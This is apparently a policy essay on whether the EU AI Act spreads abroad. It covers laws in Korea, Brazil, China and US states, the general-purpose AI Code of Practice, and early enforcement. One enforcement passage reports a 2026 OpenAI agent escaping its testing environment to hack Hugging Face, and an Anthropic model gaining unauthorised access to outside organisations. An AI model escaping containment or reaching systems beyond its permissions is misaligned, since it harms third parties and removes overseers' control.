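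No company in these cases publicly attributed its decision to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and none could have been complying with them yet. The cases do show that large AI companies can and do vary their products by region in response to laws. They have done so by removing features, adding forms or delaying a launch, all of which are cheap. Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast for general-purpose models depends on whether companies would also train separate models, which none of these companies did.

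### Laws outside the EU and the US

Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to use the EU's requirements for risky systems as a blueprint. Several have done so, usually in part.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to manage risks, keep documentation and provide human oversight for "high-impact" AI in listed fields, including health care, energy, hiring and loan decisions. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with AI and label generated content. Because the Omnibus delayed the European duties for such systems, the Korean duties for high-impact AI started almost two years before them.

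The Korean law most resembles the EU's AI Act in its list of risky uses that carry duties. Its disclosure rules are weaker evidence of European influence, since California required disclosure first. Unlike the AI Act, the Korean law bans no uses. Its highest fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, while fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korea set the threshold for extra safety duties on very large models at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. That is ten times the EU figure and matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so Korean officials seem to have borrowed from the United States as well as the EU.

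Brazil's bill is closer to the EU's AI Act. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. It would ban some uses, list high-risk ones and allow fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover. But the Senate added provisions that the AI Act lacks, including a duty on developers to pay for copyrighted works they use in training.

Chile's government proposed a bill in 2024 with risk tiers much like the EU's, which Privacy Laws & Business gives as another example of copying. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, also sorts systems by risk and requires conformity assessments for high-risk ones. Canada's government introduced a bill in 2022 with duties for "high-impact" systems, but it died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

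Unlike the EU's AI Act, Japan's AI law of May 2025 has neither risk tiers nor fines. Japan gained data flows by tightening its privacy rules, whereas the AI Act offers no similar reward. This is only one case, and Japan had its own reasons for wanting to attract AI developers, but it fits Siegmann and Anderljung's doubts that trade incentives would lead other countries to adopt similar rules.

China has shown little sign of copying EU AI rules, although the report forecast that it would copy more than the US would. It has continued to regulate one technology at a time, with rules for deepfakes from January 2023 and for generative AI services from August 2023. Since September 2025 it has required AI-generated content to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The AI Act also requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, but China's deepfake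 rules required labels before EU lawmakers had agreed on that duty, so the similarity is poor evidence of European influence.

Scholars interpret this mixed record differently. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), a survey covering Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, describes the AI Act as having an impact similar to the GDPR's. It also reports critics' concerns that EU rules may suit poorer countries badly, because those countries have different economies, social norms and capacity to enforce the law. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for EU rules on online shopping and social media.

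### Export or mutual learning

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Ben Crum, a political scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, argues that "Brussels Effect" is the wrong description of the AI Act's influence, which he expects to look more like "experimentalist governance". In this theory, which Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed in 2008, several governments face the same problem and none knows the best solution. Each writes its own rules, watches how the others' rules work, and copies what seems useful. Their laws may become more alike over time, but no single government sets the standard, and the EU learns from others as well as teaching them.

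Crum expects the de facto effect to be weak, partly because he expects the AI market to be fragmented. Like Engler, he thinks most AI applications are easier to divide by country than platforms that connect users across borders. Customers can swap one model for another, and suppliers can adapt products to each country.

This seems right for applications such as hiring software, but less so for the models they run on. Nagrath cites a count of only twelve developers whose models have probably passed the EU's threshold for "systemic risk", seven of them American. A market with so few global suppliers is closer to the kind in which Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply one standard everywhere.

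Crum also thinks the Act is difficult to copy. Apart from its bans and some disclosure rules, it mainly requires providers to assess risks, take suitable measures and document their choices. Standards bodies must fill in the details. The Act also splits supervision between national authorities, which oversee most high-risk systems, and the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. Crum sees this as a sign that the EU is keeping its options open, and doubts that another country would adopt the whole arrangement.

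Siegmann and Anderljung could answer that a government can adopt the EU's requirements for risky systems without the rest of the EU's rules, as South Korea and Brazil roughly did. An open-ended requirement may be easier to adopt than a precise one, because each country can fill in its own details.

Crum made his argument as a prediction in 2025, before the Omnibus and before the laws in Korea and Vietnam took effect. The Omnibus fits his picture of a law that the EU is still revising. But the stated reasons for its new dates are Europe's own delays with standards and authorities, so it is better evidence that the EU is learning from its own experience than from anyone else's.

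The choice between the theories also depends on how much EU influence is needed to count as a Brussels Effect. Crum places the theories on a spectrum, with the Brussels Effect at the end where everyone accepts the EU as the rule-setter. Siegmann and Anderljung count any spread of EU rules, so Korea's partial borrowing modestly supports their forecast, but it is also an example of the selective copying that Crum describes. A clearer test would be whether the EU changes its high-risk requirements after seeing how Korea's have worked, as Crum's theory, unlike Bradford's, predicts.

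## What the report implied for safety-minded work on EU rules

Siegmann and Anderljung wanted to know how much people who worry about advanced AI could achieve by working on EU policy. When they published the report, they explained that they had asked because EU rules will affect how companies develop and deploy advanced AI, at least in Europe. People can improve those rules by taking part in the policy process, and each improvement will do more good if the rules spread beyond the EU. They concluded that people who want to shape AI's effect on the world should try to improve EU rules.

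Siegmann and Anderljung already thought it likely that EU rules would matter and that outside effort could improve them. They studied whether the rules would spread because they were unsure about it. They also acknowledged that other work might do more good even if every step of the argument were true, for instance if outsiders could improve the rules only slightly.

The report found that parts of the law would spread, which should encourage people who had expected EU rules to stay in Europe but discourage those who had expected companies to follow all of them everywhere.

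### Good rules and strict rules

Suppose Europe accounts for 20% of the AI market and companies extend an EU rule to half of the rest. The rule then covers 60% of the market, so an improvement to it does three times as much good as it would if the rule applied only in Europe, and a mistake does three times as much harm. This calculation suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as biased hiring decisions. The risk of a catastrophe caused by one very capable model may depend more on whether a handful of developers follow the rule.

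One such mistake in the AI Act proposal was the requirement that the data behind high-risk systems be "free of errors and complete", which Siegmann and Anderljung called nearly impossible. They expected lawmakers to soften it, and the adopted Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". If the original wording had survived, companies might have applied it worldwide, because following a training data rule only in Europe means developing a separate version from an early stage.

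Foreign copies of a bad EU rule can also outlast the original. If the EU repeals the rule, a company that follows it by choice can stop, but a legislature that has copied it must amend its own law.

The argument also requires good rules to spread, whereas Bradford's theory is about strict rules. A costly rule that prevents no harm could spread because making two versions of the product would cost even more. A valuable rule might stay in Europe because companies can comply by changing a setting only for European users. Foreign customers who see EU compliance as a sign of quality would favour products that follow good rules, but only if they can tell which rules are good.

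Siegmann and Anderljung were about 75% confident that a stronger Brussels Effect would be desirable. They thought it could reduce the pressure on companies and governments to compete by cutting back on safety, and could give leading developers a common understanding of the risks. But it could also leave less room for experiments, make inadequate rules harder to change and crowd out better ones, and it might affect American companies more than Chinese ones. They were more confident about improving the rules than about helping them spread, and expected improving them to be more valuable.

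Siegmann and Anderljung urged EU policymakers to write rules that could be adapted as AI became more capable. They asked AI researchers to work on explainability, fairness, transparency, robustness and human oversight, because regulators would need usable standards in these areas. For example, the draft AI Act required that the person overseeing a high-risk system "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. A standards body cannot turn that requirement into a test unless researchers can explain what the system is doing.

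Siegmann and Anderljung recommended working with the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, as well as with lawmakers. The standards bodies' work turned out to matter, because late standards became one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk requirements.

### Rules for the most capable models

People concerned with advanced AI also need the rules to cover the most capable models, which the 2021 proposal did only indirectly. It based a system's risk level on its intended purpose, which suits a hiring tool better than a model with thousands of possible uses. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) point out that a company building a product on someone else's model may be unable to make the technical changes the law requires.

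Lawmakers considered several solutions. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations among EU governments, proposed treating a general-purpose system as high-risk only if its developer explicitly intended it for a high-risk use. In May 2022 France proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to these systems, with exemptions for small companies and for developers that ruled out high-risk uses. The adopted Act instead gives developers of general-purpose models their own duties, regardless of how customers use the models. Developers must document each model, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

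Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models or change the threshold.

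The voluntary Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who follow it write a framework that defines how much risk they will accept and what they will do as a model approaches that limit. The framework must cover four dangers: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

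Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for these dangers, usually with independent evaluators, and compares the results with its own limits. It then sends the AI Office a report that justifies the release. After release, it must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list, which bears out the worry that EU rules might affect American companies more. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in another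 way that they comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Which duties would travel

Under Siegmann and Anderljung's cost model, companies would probably apply the testing and security duties outside Europe too. A developer usually sells the same underlying model everywhere, so it can test the model once for all its customers. If it changes the training because of the tests, users in every country get the changed model. Security is even harder to limit to Europe, because a thief who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it anywhere, so protecting only the European copies would be pointless.

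A company also has little reason to keep separate risk frameworks for Europe and everywhere else, though Siegmann and Anderljung expected that applying risk management globally would require extra staff.

Developers can comply with other duties in the EU alone. A developer can send incident reports only to the AI Office. It can also block dangerous requests with a filter that runs only for European users, though it might run the filter everywhere to protect its reputation. The stage of development at which a duty applies therefore matters to anyone who wants EU rules to make AI safer worldwide. A duty to train a model to refuse help with biological weapons should spread more readily than a duty to filter its answers, even if both work equally well in Europe.

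xAI's partial signature fits this reasoning. Copyright rules can affect the choice of training data, which is hard to vary by region. In a statement that The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes, xAI praised the promotion of safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". A company may object most to the duties that it cannot confine to Europe.

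Signatures on the Code are weak evidence of a Brussels Effect. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within the following year, before the Code existed. For these companies, any EU influence would be limited to changes they would not otherwise have made, such as giving outside evaluators more access or protecting their models better. Outsiders would need to compare the companies' practices before and after August 2025 to identify such changes.

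Anderljung, one of the 13 experts, was a vice-chair of the group that worked on companies' internal risk management, so he was doing the kind of work that his and Siegmann's argument recommends. His debate with Engler and his 2023 summary with Siegmann both came before the EU adopted the Act, so they don't show how he and Siegmann think their forecasts have fared.

### Enforcement so far

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and restrict their sale. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

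The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than thirty companies received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their special duties.

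Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made the use of these powers urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

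Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The dispute matters for the argument about EU policy work because the EU's influence over foreign developers comes from their wish to sell in Europe, but a model can do damage during testing. If the duties apply only once a model is on the EU market, they will miss some of the dangers that people concerned about advanced AI fear most.

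The EU may also lack the staff to use its powers. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung noted that the proposal allowed large fines but regulators might not have enough experts. The AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In late November civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

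The backgrounds of the officials who enforce the rules may matter as much as their number. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, writes that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has paid particular attention to AI catastrophes. He contrasts its priorities with those of an AI ethics tradition centred on human rights. If he is right, safety-minded people can influence how the EU applies its rules, but others will dispute whether that influence improves the rules.

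### California and New York

The closest American counterparts to the Code's safety chapter are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
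| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

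The similarities more likely come from company practice than from the EU. By May 2024, when 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, several had already done so. SB 53's preamble describes such frameworks as voluntarily adopted by the major developers. Like South Korea's law, the American laws use the computing threshold from President Biden's executive order rather than the EU's. In August 2024, before the EU experts had published a first draft of the Code, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill requiring safety plans, which the governor vetoed.

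Some evidence links SB 53 to the EU's Code. Drafts of the Code were public from November 2024, months before SB 53 took its final form in the summer of 2025. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was one of the Code's 13 experts and also a lead writer of the expert report on which California based SB 53. But he could have carried ideas in either direction.

New York mainly followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble SB 53 and said that it built on California's framework. Siegmann and Anderljung thought states might copy EU rules before Congress did, and saw this as a reason to consider working on state policy as well. States have acted before Congress, but there is little sign that they started from the EU's text.

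### Could the form spread without the rights?

Almada and Radu, legal scholars at the European University Institute in Florence, agree that parts of the AI Act will probably spread, but they fear the result. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and modelled it on product safety law, which treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This approach works for a machine that might injure someone, but less well for a loss of privacy or dignity, or for many small wrongs that add up to a large one.

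Companies must also turn the Act's broad requirements into software, often using technical standards written by private bodies that are seldom open to the public. Almada and Radu expect people abroad to assume that a system meeting strict EU standards also respects their rights. Developers would then give less attention to whatever the standards leave out. Foreign legislatures with little technical expertise might copy the Act along with its gaps. Almada and Radu call this the "Brussels Side-Effect". Burns's *The Real “Brussels Effect” and Responsible Global Use of AI* (2024) similarly warns that the EU's influence could harm democracy in poorer countries.

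Almada and Radu concede that other countries, which don't share the EU's legal limits, can add rights-based rules, and they cite a Brazilian bill that proposes individual rights. They therefore think the side effect is more likely to come from companies' own choices than from copied laws. Alongside the Act, the GDPR and its many foreign counterparts already give people rights over their data.

The adopted Act also contains some protections of this kind. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation, and public bodies must assess how some systems will affect fundamental rights before using them. However, the cost model gives a reason to doubt that companies will extend these protections abroad. Explaining decisions costs more with each person who asks, and each public body's use of a system needs its own assessment, whereas a more robust model can serve every country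 once the developer has built it. The market may therefore spread the Act's technical requirements more readily than its protection of rights, as Almada and Radu fear, and foreign legislatures would then have to enact the missing protections themselves.

Almada and Radu's objection is weaker if a country would otherwise have no AI law, since copying only the product safety rules still gives it some protection. The objection is stronger where the EU's model displaces something better. Their example is the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights while the EU was finishing the Act. EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for consistency with the Act, and under a draft of its instructions it was to seek full compatibility. The EU was therefore using diplomacy to extend an approach that Almada and Radu considered too narrow, in the forum best placed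 to correct it.
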